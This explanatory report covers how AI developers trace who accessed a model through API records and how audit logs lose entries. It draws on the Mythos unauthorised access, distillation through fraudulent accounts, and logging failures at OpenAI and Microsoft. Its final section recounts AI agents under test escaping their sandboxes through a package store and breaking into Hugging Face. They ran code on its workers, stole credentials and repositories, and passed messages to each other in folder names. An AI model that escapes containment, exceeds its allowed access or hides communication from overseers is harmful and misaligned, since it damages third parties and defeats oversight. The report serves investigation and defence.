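Most people who use a frontier model reach it through an API. Developers charge by the token, so they have a commercial reason to log every request. These logs are therefore likely to be more complete than records of who entered a facility or opened a checkpoint file. However, it is often harder to identify the person behind each entry, because a request may pass through several other companies before it reaches the developer.

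A hypothetical lawyer reviews contracts with a program that her firm rents from a software company. She opens a contract and clicks "summarise". The program, which runs on the software company's servers, combines the contract with instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model's developer, along with the software company's API key. The developer's system uses the key to find the software company's account and checks that the account is within its limits. It gives the request an identifier and passes the prompt to an inference server, where the model produces a summary. The system counts the tokens in the prompt and the summary, then returns the summary, the identifier and the count to the program, which shows the lawyer the summary.

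Because the developer has dealt only with the software company, it cannot know that the lawyer or her firm exists unless the prompt mentions them.

### Four records of one request

The request can leave traces in up to four records, and no single organisation holds them all.

| Record | What the lawyer's click adds | Who holds it if the developer sells directly | Who holds it if a cloud company resells the model |
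|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing data | Key, model, time and number of tokens | The developer | The cloud company, which may pass totals to the developer |
| Stored prompts and outputs | The contract and the summary | The developer, if it stores them | The cloud company, the customer or nobody, depending on settings and contract |
| Administrative log | Nothing | The developer, which may let the customer read it | The cloud company, which may let the customer read it |
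| Customer's own logs | The lawyer's login and her click | The software company | The software company |

The developer's usage data may have an entry for each request, but the customer often sees only totals, such as the tokens each key used in a day. A few hundred requests by an intruder can go unnoticed in such a total.

Stored prompts and outputs can show what a user was trying to do, which token counts can't, since a contract and a piece of attack code can have the same number of tokens. The text may also identify a user by accident, because people sign emails and leave their names in file paths. However, developers usually delete the text on a schedule, and some customers have agreements that the developer won't store it at all. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic now combines such agreements with automated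 monitoring for misuse.

The administrative log records changes to an account, such as a new key, a new user or a different permission. If an engineer created the software company's key a year before the lawyer's click, an investigator can find the engineer's name in the log, but the engineer may have had nothing to do with the request. Entries can also go missing from the log, as happened at OpenAI.

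Only the software company's logs contain the lawyer's name. To connect her with the developer's entry, an investigator needs something that appears in both records. The request identifier is ideal if the program saved it. Otherwise the investigator has to match requests by time and size. If the program sends 30 requests a minute and the two clocks may differ by up to 10 seconds either way, about ten requests could match by time. Token counts would probably separate most of them.

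OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers attach a code for the end user to each request. If a customer does this, the AI developer can see that one person sent a suspicious series of requests, but only the customer can match the code to a name. The code is optional, and the developer has to trust the customer to enter it correctly.

When customers use a model through a cloud company, the developer doesn't hold most of these records. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon's audit log records by default that an account called a model. Prompts and outputs are logged only if the customer turns this on, and they go to the customer's own storage. An investigator at the developer might therefore need Amazon's help to identify the account and the customer's help to read the text. Contracts between developers and cloud companies are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how much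 of this information each developer routinely receives.

### Why a complete list of requests can fail to identify the user

Even a complete record of API requests identifies only the key used for each one. When a team shares a key, the developer's records can't show which member made a request. The customer's records might, if each person's script ran under a personal login on the customer's machines.

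When a thief uses a stolen API key, the requests appear under the victim's account. Requests from an unfamiliar network address, at odd hours, or about subjects the customer never deals with are useful clues. These are not proof, because a customer that moves to a new server or starts a new project produces the same signs. If the theft happened inside the customer's network, the requests may come from a familiar address.

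A developer may not know who uses its model through a contractor or reseller. It may give a contracting firm one account and never receive a list of the staff who use it, or it may issue personal logins and not learn when someone changes jobs. The developer can see a reseller's account, but only the reseller may know which customer paid for each request. An illegal reseller has little reason to keep good records or share them.

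One organisation can also run many accounts, each of which looks like a small, separate customer. The developer sees the full scale of the organisation's use only after linking them. The number of accounts can therefore be far below the number of people using a model or far above the number of organisations, and the developer may not know which error is larger.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

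In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and restricted access to selected organisations. The announcement, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

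On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

The group reportedly gained access to Mythos using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Its members used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

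Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". That wording suggests that the company learned of the access from the report, about two weeks after the access began, although it may have suspected something earlier. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The investigation was still open on 22 April, and no published outcome is easy to find.

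The logs are not public either, and it is unclear from the reports whether the contractor's account was supposed to have access to Mythos. If it was, Anthropic's usage data may have been correct and complete and still shown nothing worse than an approved account asking for simple websites. If it was not, Anthropic could have detected the mismatch on the first day by comparing the accounts that were calling Mythos with the accounts it had approved.

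Bloomberg's source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because the vendor's environment may have offered those models too. But Anthropic was reporting an absence of evidence, so the value of its statement depends on how much it and the vendor had logged.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies. He was estimating from outside, but the number is plausible, since 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000. The vendor may not have been one of the approved companies. AI developers commonly use contractors for work such as testing models, so an investigator who started from the publicly named partners could have missed the vendor.

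### Fraudulent and resold accounts

The Mythos group was small and apparently more curious than hostile. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes use on a much larger scale. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, so even a perfect log of reads from the weight files would not record it.

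Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, which together make about 16.5 million. (Just Security, a law and policy site, later gave the number of accounts as "more than 24,000", which is slightly firmer than Anthropic's own wording.)

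Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A busy office could easily produce that many, so most of the accounts may have looked unremarkable individually. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, presumably fewer than 1,000, so they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts to find the campaigns. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst seemed harmless by itself, but not when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts linked to DeepSeek also had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

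Grouping accounts and identifying who runs them are separate steps. To identify the operators, Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own systems. It said that metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

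Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check them. It also competes with the three companies and used the findings to argue for export controls. OpenAI has given some support to the case against DeepSeek. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, but it was presumably working from its own records.

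Grouping accounts by shared features can link unrelated customers. Suppose account A has the same payment card as account B, and B has the same network address as account C. A program that joins any accounts with a feature in common will put all three in one group, even though A and C share nothing. This is useful if one organisation runs all three, but if B and C belong to different tenants of the same office building, the program has added an innocent customer to the group.

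The other error is to leave out accounts that belong, which happens when an account has no visible link to the rest. Moonshot's campaign, for example, was harder to recognise as one operation because it used varied account types. A count of grouped accounts doesn't show how many were left out. Anthropic reported the 24,000 accounts it found but gave no estimate of how many it missed.

Resellers make both errors more likely. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, and it said that the companies got access through commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. In one case, a network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Because such an account has more than one user, an investigator who attributes all its requests to one AI company will blame that company for other people's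 work, while one who sets the account aside as a reseller's will miss the copying. Investigators have to sort the requests individually, and they may have little information to sort them by after the developer deletes the prompts.

Anthropic didn't say whether those 20,000 accounts were among the 24,000. If they were, resellers ran most of the 24,000, and that total is a better measure of the resale trade than of the size of the three companies' operations. The network also spread its traffic across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so no single company's usage data would have covered all of it. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with cloud companies and other AI developers, which should help each of them recognise its part of the traffic.

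Resold access also complicates investigations of cyberattacks. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials said attackers combined hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

An attacker who runs an open model on their own machine sends no requests to a developer, so there is no API record to find. If the attacker uses a reseller, the developer may have a full set of entries, but all under the wrong name. The officials' quoted remarks establish that some attackers use resellers, but not how many.

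### What identity checks and restricted access add

A developer can reduce these problems by checking who its customers are. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring someone at an organisation to provide a government identity document before the organisation could use certain models through the API. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

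These checks mainly help an investigator work out whom to ask next. A verified account should lead to a real company, while an unverified one may lead only to an email address that nobody answers. The company may have its own logs, and it has a reason to cooperate if it wants to keep its access. Verification also makes it harder to run thousands of accounts, because each needs an identity, and it gives the developer another way to group them.

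But a developer usually verifies an account once, then accepts requests made with its key for months. In the earlier example, a check on the software company would show who runs the contract program but nothing about the lawyer. Suppose the company has 30 engineers and 5,000 end users. If all its traffic uses one key, verification narrows the search to 5,030 people, plus anyone who has stolen the key or borrowed a login. Separate keys for the program and for each engineer would narrow it much further without any new identity check. For a request from the program, the investigator would still need the company's logs to identify the end user.

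The strength of a check also depends on what the developer asked for. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, argues that AI companies set their own tiers of access ad hoc, without a shared standard. For example, OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, while Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. A "trusted" user at one company may therefore have passed a different check from one at another, and an investigator who receives records from both can't assume the label means the same thing in each.

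Restricted programmes make an investigation smaller. When a model has about 50 approved customers, the developer can contact each of them within a day and ask for a list of users. It can also require by contract that customers use personal logins, attach a code identifying the end user to every request, and let the developer see their logs. These conditions would have to cover contractors too. In the Mythos case, a contractor's credential reportedly gave several people access, and verifying the contractor's employer more thoroughly would not have identified any of them.

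The US government put a different demand on customer records when it restricted access by nationality. According to RUSI, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. Its share prospectus said this was to ensure compliance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions.

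Neither account shows that missing records forced Anthropic to cut off everyone. The company may also have wanted to act quickly or avoid legal risk. But the order would have been very hard to apply to individual API customers. A US company with a verified account may employ engineers of many nationalities who all use the same key, and its own customers may live anywhere. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who were easier to identify because US employers have to check each employee's identity and right to work.

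## Testing a log for missing entries

Before relying on any of these logs, an investigator needs to know whether entries are missing. The investigator can't prove from a log alone that it is complete, but tests can detect many losses. Which test works depends on where the entries were lost.

### How entries disappear on the way to storage

When an engineer creates an API key, the program that creates it should also write a log entry. The entry waits in a queue until a collector, a separate program that gathers entries from many sources, sends it to storage, where investigators can search it.

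The entry may never reach the queue, perhaps because nobody wrote the code to log that action or because the program has the wrong address for the queue. The engineer still gets a working key, so they have no reason to suspect a problem.

An entry can also disappear because storage stops responding. The OpenTelemetry Collector, a widely used open-source program, holds undelivered entries in a queue. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, this queue often has room for 1,000 batches by default, and the collector keeps trying to deliver a batch for up to five minutes. If storage is down for ten minutes and ten batches arrive each second, a 1,000-batch queue fills in 100 seconds and the collector drops new arrivals. At one batch per second, the queue doesn't fill, but the collector starts discarding the oldest batches after five minutes.

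A crash erases a queue held only in memory. Keeping the queue on disk prevents this loss unless the disk fails or runs out of space. Some companies add a larger queue between programs, using software such as Kafka, which can hold entries through a long outage but deletes them when they pass its retention limit.

Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs in September 2024 because servers could not upload the entries they had collected. The problem began on 2 September with a bug in an internal monitoring program, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, says the part of the program that uploaded entries froze while the rest kept collecting entries and saving them to a local cache. On some machines the cache filled up, and the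 program overwrote the oldest entries.

Restarting the program unfroze it, and it then uploaded whatever was left in the cache. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but did not begin restarting the program regularly until two weeks later, and some services had gaps until 3 October. The company told Cybersecurity Dive that it had dealt with the problem by reversing a change to the service. The incomplete logs included sign-ins to Entra, the service that many companies use to check their employees' identities. Microsoft also undercharged customers of a code-signing service because signing entries were missing, so a log can be incomplete even when a company has a commercial reason to keep it complete.

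The receiving system can reject entries that arrive late. GitHub, which hosts software code, lets large customers send its audit log to storage of their choice. If a customer pauses the transfer, GitHub holds the entries for seven days, according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*. But the monitoring service Datadog accepts only entries from the past 18 hours. A customer that pauses a transfer to Datadog for two days could therefore lose about 30 hours of entries that GitHub had kept.

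Entries that reach storage later expire on schedule, unless someone deletes them first.

### Losses under heavy load

A queue can overflow without an outage if a machine produces entries faster than the collector can process them. Tools that log system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system (for example, to open a file), are especially prone to this. A busy server can make millions of these requests per second.

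*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied "super producers", processes that generate huge numbers of events in a short time. The researchers ran a script that made system calls for 30 seconds at various speeds, then compared the number of calls with the number each logging tool processed. Sekar, Kimm and Aich ran similar tests in *eAudit* with ordinary workloads, such as a simulated mail server. They used simple programs for their first tests because they needed to know in advance how many calls each would make.

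| Tool | Loss in Jiang and colleagues' tests | Loss in Sekar and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 31–33% on one processor core, 98.5–98.9% on 32 cores | Over 95% in the worst case |
| LTTng | None on one core, about 60–72% on 32 cores | Not tested |
| Linux Audit | Nearly all | None, but programs ran five to eight times slower |
| CamFlow | Not tested directly | About 66% on the mail server test |
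| ProvBPF | Not tested | About 98% on the mail server test |

Two teams got seemingly contradictory results for Linux Audit, perhaps because they tested it under different loads. When Sekar and colleagues ran one process at a time, the tool apparently slowed the process enough for logging to keep up. Jiang and colleagues ran a process on every core, and the tool began losing nearly all entries at 1% of the script's top speed. The two teams may also have used different settings.

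In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) likewise found that existing audit systems failed to produce entries for the vast majority of attack events. Both teams built tools that lost nothing in their own tests, so losses on this scale are avoidable. They are unlikely in a door log that gains a few hundred entries a day. The risk is greatest for detailed host logs, such as one that records every file opened on an inference server. That log could show an engineer copying the cached weights, but the entry might be lost if the server was busy at the time.

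### OpenAI's missing audit entries

OpenAI lost entries at the first step. In November 2025, its engineers split one large service into several smaller ones, each handling part of the API. One new service lacked a setting it needed to send audit entries to Kafka. It still created keys and added users when customers asked, but it dropped the entries for those actions.

OpenAI listed 18 affected types of event in its account of the incident. The log lost entries for creating, updating and deleting API keys, service accounts and projects, and for adding, updating and deleting users. It also lost entries for invitations that customers sent, accepted or deleted, for updates to an organisation's settings, and for updates to and deletions of rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the API.

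OpenAI had alerts that should have caught the failure, but an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring. It had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. Customers noticed the gap first, and OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026. Its engineers found messages in other logs about failed writes to Kafka, identified the missing setting and deployed a fix at 19:04, about three months after the failure began.

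Recovering the entries was harder. OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure for a detailed history of changes to its database, but none was available. OpenAI's own systems for passing on database changes had not kept all the old changes either. On 22 February, OpenAI began rebuilding entries from the data it still had.

A database usually stores the current state of an item, such as an API key and its permissions, so a new value replaces the old one. OpenAI could therefore rebuild only the latest update to each API key, service account, organisation, project, user and rate limit. If someone had widened a key's permissions in December and narrowed them in January, the rebuilt log would show only the January change.

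None of the rebuilt entries has its actor field, which identified the user or service account behind a change and the network address it came from. OpenAI had not stored those details anywhere else, so they cannot be recovered. A rebuilt entry can show that someone created a key, but not who. OpenAI suggested that customers consult their own records of logins and approved changes.

OpenAI did not publish the number of customers or entries affected. In *Service Account API keys Disappearing*, a thread on its developer forum, customers reported that API keys they had not deleted had vanished. One participant recalled that another customer had searched the audit log for a missing key and found nothing. The participant suggested that the logging failure might be the reason, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. While the log was omitting deletions, a customer who found no entry for a missing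 key could not tell from the log whether a colleague, an intruder or OpenAI had removed it.

### Regular signals from the logger

The simplest way to test for a gap is to check for heartbeats, short entries that the logging program sends at fixed intervals. If heartbeats should arrive every minute and none has arrived for five minutes, the program has probably crashed or lost its connection.

GitHub runs a similar but slower check on transfers of its audit log. According to GitHub's *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available* (2024), the purpose is to ensure that transfers "do not fail silently". The check runs every 24 hours and emails the customer if a transfer is set up incorrectly. The customer then has six days to fix the setup, within the seven days that GitHub holds the entries.

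An early warning matters because missing entries may still be waiting in a queue. On 1 April 2026, GitHub's audit service could not reach its storage for 28 minutes after a credential change failed. GitHub (2026) reported that an alert reached its staff after six minutes and that some entries arrived up to 29 minutes late, but none were lost. GitHub did not specify what kind of check raised the alert.

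A heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals, detects faults only along the route it takes. During Microsoft's 2024 failure, the monitoring program kept running and collecting entries, so a heartbeat showing only that it was running would have looked normal. A heartbeat sent through the frozen uploader would have stopped. At OpenAI, a heartbeat sent from the misconfigured service through Kafka would have revealed the fault almost immediately, but one from any other service would have kept arriving.

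Heartbeats are also poor at detecting partial losses. If an overloaded collector drops 30% of what it receives, about seven in ten heartbeats still arrive, and an alarm that tolerates an occasional missed signal may never go off. Heartbeats also can't show whether someone has deleted a single entry.

### Sequence numbers

Numbering the entries can reveal much smaller losses. If a program numbers its entries in sequence and storage holds 1,041 and 1,043 but not 1,042, one entry is missing. An investigator can use the times of the entries on either side to narrow down when it was written.

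The test catches entries that an overloaded queue dropped, that failed to arrive, or that someone deleted from the middle of the log. If Microsoft's monitoring program had numbered its entries, the overwritten ones would have left a gap in the series. Numbering also reveals duplicates, as well as missing entries that duplicates would hide in a simple count. GitHub's system may deliver some entries twice, so a customer that should have 1,000 entries could lose ten, receive ten duplicates and still count 1,000.

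A gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry only if the program assigns each number before the entry can get lost. If the collector assigns the numbers instead, entries lost on the way to it leave no gap. Numbering would not have helped at OpenAI if the service had assigned numbers only when it successfully published an entry.

Numbering entries doesn't reveal losses at the end of a series. If the last stored entry is 1,043, an investigator can't tell whether the program wrote 1,044 and 1,045. Including the latest number in each heartbeat solves this as long as heartbeats get through. A restart that resets the counter to 1 can hide a loss in the same way, unless the program records each restart and the last number before it. Someone with full control of the log could delete an entry and renumber the rest, so the log also needs cryptographic protection.

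### Alerts on the number of entries

A security team can also watch for a drop in the number of entries. It should count each type separately. A busy log may gain a million entries a day for API requests and only 20 for new keys, so the total would hardly change if the entries for new keys stopped. OpenAI added monitoring for unexpected drops in each event type after its failure.

Such an alert can detect a loss sooner when the event normally happens more often. If events occur independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no events is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number.

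For a type that averages 20 entries a day, the probability of a silent day is

e^(−20) ≈ 0.000000002,

or about 2 in a billion. A day without entries is therefore almost certainly a fault. For a type that averages one entry a week, the expected number in three weeks is 3, so the probability of three silent weeks is

e^(−3) ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. A team that raised an alarm after every such silence would have many false alarms.

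A silence has only a 1 in 1,000 probability of happening by chance if it lasts long enough that the team would have expected about 6.9 entries, since e^(−6.9) is about 0.001.

| Average rate | Probability of a silent day | Silence needed before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 2 in a billion | 8 hours |
| 1 a day | 37% | 7 days |
| 1 a week | 87% | 48 days |
| 1 a quarter | 99% | 21 months |

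Rare events can go unrecorded for months without anyone noticing. Some of them matter a great deal to an investigation, such as turning off read logging for a bucket of model weights or restoring a backup to a new machine.

Pooling counts across customers helps with some of these cases. A customer that creates one key a week would have needed 48 days to detect OpenAI's failure by this rule, and one that creates a key each quarter would not have detected it before the fix. If 1,000 customers each create one key a week, though, OpenAI should see about 143 new keys a day, and 70 minutes without a logged key creation would be enough to detect the failure. But a pooled count can hide a fault that affects only one customer.

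A partial loss of entries is harder to detect than a complete one. For a type of entry that averages 20 a day, a team might set an alarm for any day with nine or fewer. With no entries missing, the alarm would go off by chance on about 0.5% of days. If a fault removed half the entries, it would go off on about 46% of days, and the team would probably find out within a few days. If a fault removed 10%, it would go off on only about 1.5% of days, and the team might not notice for two months.

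Real activity is also less regular than the formula assumes. Engineers create few keys on Sundays and may create 50 on the day a new project starts. If a type averages 20 entries a day only because of weekday traffic, a Sunday with no entries may be normal. Comparing each day with the same day in earlier weeks corrects for the weekly pattern, but bursts still make long gaps more common than the table suggests.

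An alert for drops in log volume compares the current count of entries with a normal level. If a program has never logged a certain action, the count for that action has always been zero, so it can't drop and trigger the alert.

### Comparison with a second record

Comparing a log with a second record of the same events avoids several of these problems. An investigator matches the entries in both records for the same period and looks for events that appear in only one. A single unmatched event can reveal a missing entry, even if events of that kind are rare.

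OpenAI could have made such a comparison with data it already had. Its database listed the existing API keys, and each new key should have had a creation entry in the audit log. The first key without one would have pointed to the fault in November. A daily comparison could still miss a key created and deleted between two checks, if the database kept no trace of it. After the failure, OpenAI said it was adding a record of who made a change to its database, so that the database would provide a second source for the field missing from the log.

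From 17 February to 17 November 2025, a fault at Microsoft kept some Entra sign-ins from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, a product that companies use to spot suspicious activity, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026). The missing entries were still available in Entra, so a customer could have found the gap by comparing sign-ins in the two products. Customers that relied on Defender may have missed alerts for nine months.

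Microsoft told customers about the fault on 16 March 2026, more than three months after fixing it. By then the earliest missing entries were almost 13 months old. A customer that kept its Entra records for exactly a year would already have lost the records from the first four weeks of the fault, and could no longer use them to replace the missing entries from that period.

The two records also need to be independent. In the 2024 failure, some of the Entra entries that Microsoft lost should have gone on to three of its security products, Sentinel, Purview and Defender. Copies in those products could be missing the same entries because they depended on the same deliveries, so agreement between the copies would have been no evidence that either was complete. Even independent records can agree because both missed an event, such as a visit through a door with no badge reader or camera.

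When no suitable second record exists, a tester can create one by performing a set of actions and writing them down, then check whether each appears in the log. This can also help estimate the share of events the log misses. Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was doing something similar when he found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he was trying to trigger audit entries on 4 July 2025 when he noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file without the log recording it.

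Accounts differ on what the log lacked. *Incident 1218* (AI Incident Database) describes access without an audit entry, *AI assistant* (heise online) reports that Copilot generated an empty entry, and *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (TonyRedmond, 2025) refers to missing file data. If the entries existed but lacked file names, counting them or checking for gaps in their numbering would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the entry with the known action does reveal it, because the tester knows which file Copilot opened.

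Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August. On 14 August, it had told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, so those who later reviewed their 2025 logs would have had no notice from Microsoft that file accesses might be missing. Korman also learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a more systematic test of Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building AI agents. Researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four types of event that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged did not appear. One of the missing types should have recorded changes to the agent's activity logging, including turning it off.

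Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, and the researchers confirmed that the entries appeared. When they repeated the test in November, two types were missing again. By January one of these appeared some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A single test can miss an intermittent fault like this. If the log records half of all such events, one test has a 50% chance of missing the fault, and five independent tests have about a 3% chance of all missing it.

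Testers should also repeat their checks after software updates. OpenAI's failure followed the reorganisation of a service, Microsoft's 2024 failure followed a fix for another bug, and the Defender fault began with a change to its code. Each log had worked before the change, so a test run before then would not have found the loss.

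## Reconstructing access from a record with gaps

When tests show that a log has lost entries, an investigator has to reconstruct who accessed what, and when, from the entries that remain. Gaps make the reconstruction incomplete, and they also distort it if some kinds of event are more likely to go unrecorded than others.

Suppose a developer's systems have 1,000 access events in a month. Routine events, such as a backup service reading a file, make up 900 of them, and the log records 99% of these. The other 100 are unusual, such as an engineer opening weights on a machine whose logging often fails, and the log records 60% of them.

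| Kind of event | Events | Recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Unusual | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

Overall coverage is 95%, which sounds nearly complete. But 40 of the 49 missing events are unusual, and the share of unusual events in the log is

60 / 951 ≈ 6.3%,

compared with a true share of 10%. An investigator who took the log at face value would underestimate the share of unusual access by more than a third.

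Gaps in a log make it harder to reconstruct a sequence of events than to estimate a total. If a theft takes five unusual steps and the log has an independent 60% chance of recording each, the chance that all five appear is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the chance that none appears is about 1%. The investigator will therefore probably see only part of the theft, and may connect the wrong steps. Suppose an engineer restores a backup to a new machine, and a second person logs in to that machine and copies the weights. If the log is missing the second person's login, the engineer will appear to have copied them.

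Gaps can also make an intrusion seem to start later than it did, so the earliest surviving entry gives only the latest date on which access could have begun. If a thief reads one file a week under the same conditions, there is a 16% chance (0.4²) that the first two reads are missing from the log, which would mean the theft began at least two weeks before the first entry.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

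In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and let them install software through Artifactory, a package store on its own network.

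According to OpenAI, agents found a way onto the internet through Artifactory on 8 July. They then took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the production programs ("workers") that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face had good records of the attacker's actions but little evidence of its identity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and attributes them to an autonomous agent system. The company did not yet know which model powered the agents.

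Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. According to its summary, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (UTC). It reconstructed them from the agents' logs on the Modal sandbox, then matched them with its own logs. Much of its evidence therefore came from a machine it didn't own, and was available only because its staff retrieved the logs while stopping the attack.

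They retrieved only some of those logs and could decipher most of the agents' encrypted payloads, so the count of 17,600 is a minimum. Agents also had other routes to Hugging Face. For example, one agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file through Artifactory, so the sandbox's logs may not record that download.

The length of the attack depends on which actions are included. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Both figures can be right because the earlier actions took place on the outside sandbox.

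OpenAI had stored transcripts of each agent's reasoning and actions, but its Artifactory records did not reliably show which agent had done what. Until early July, many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so an entry made with it could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. By 9 July, agents were instead obtaining anonymous access tokens, which presumably identified them no better.

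The two companies took four days to realise that they were investigating the same incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity on its own network, but nothing yet linked that activity to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it already had. OpenAI makes a slightly narrower claim, that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

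A matching credential was suggestive but not conclusive, because users had exposed some Hugging Face credentials publicly and a second attacker could have found the same ones. The evidence of a connection became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same third-party storage account. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July had not listed any hostnames or accounts, so OpenAI could not have searched its logs for them. If the companies had exchanged these identifiers on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

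*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes a third record, collected by the security firm HiddenLayer. The firm's monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories where agents had left tools, command output and stolen files. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in its catalogue, or 94%. This nearly complete copy still covers only a small part of the incident, because the uploads spanned 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign of about 108 hours, and only some of the activity in those hours passed through the two repositories.

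### How the account changed as the data grew

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits and the data available during each.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
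| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

The message board was a section of Artifactory where agents left each other messages in folder names. Most of its entries were fragments of files. The entries included about 63,000 separate messages.

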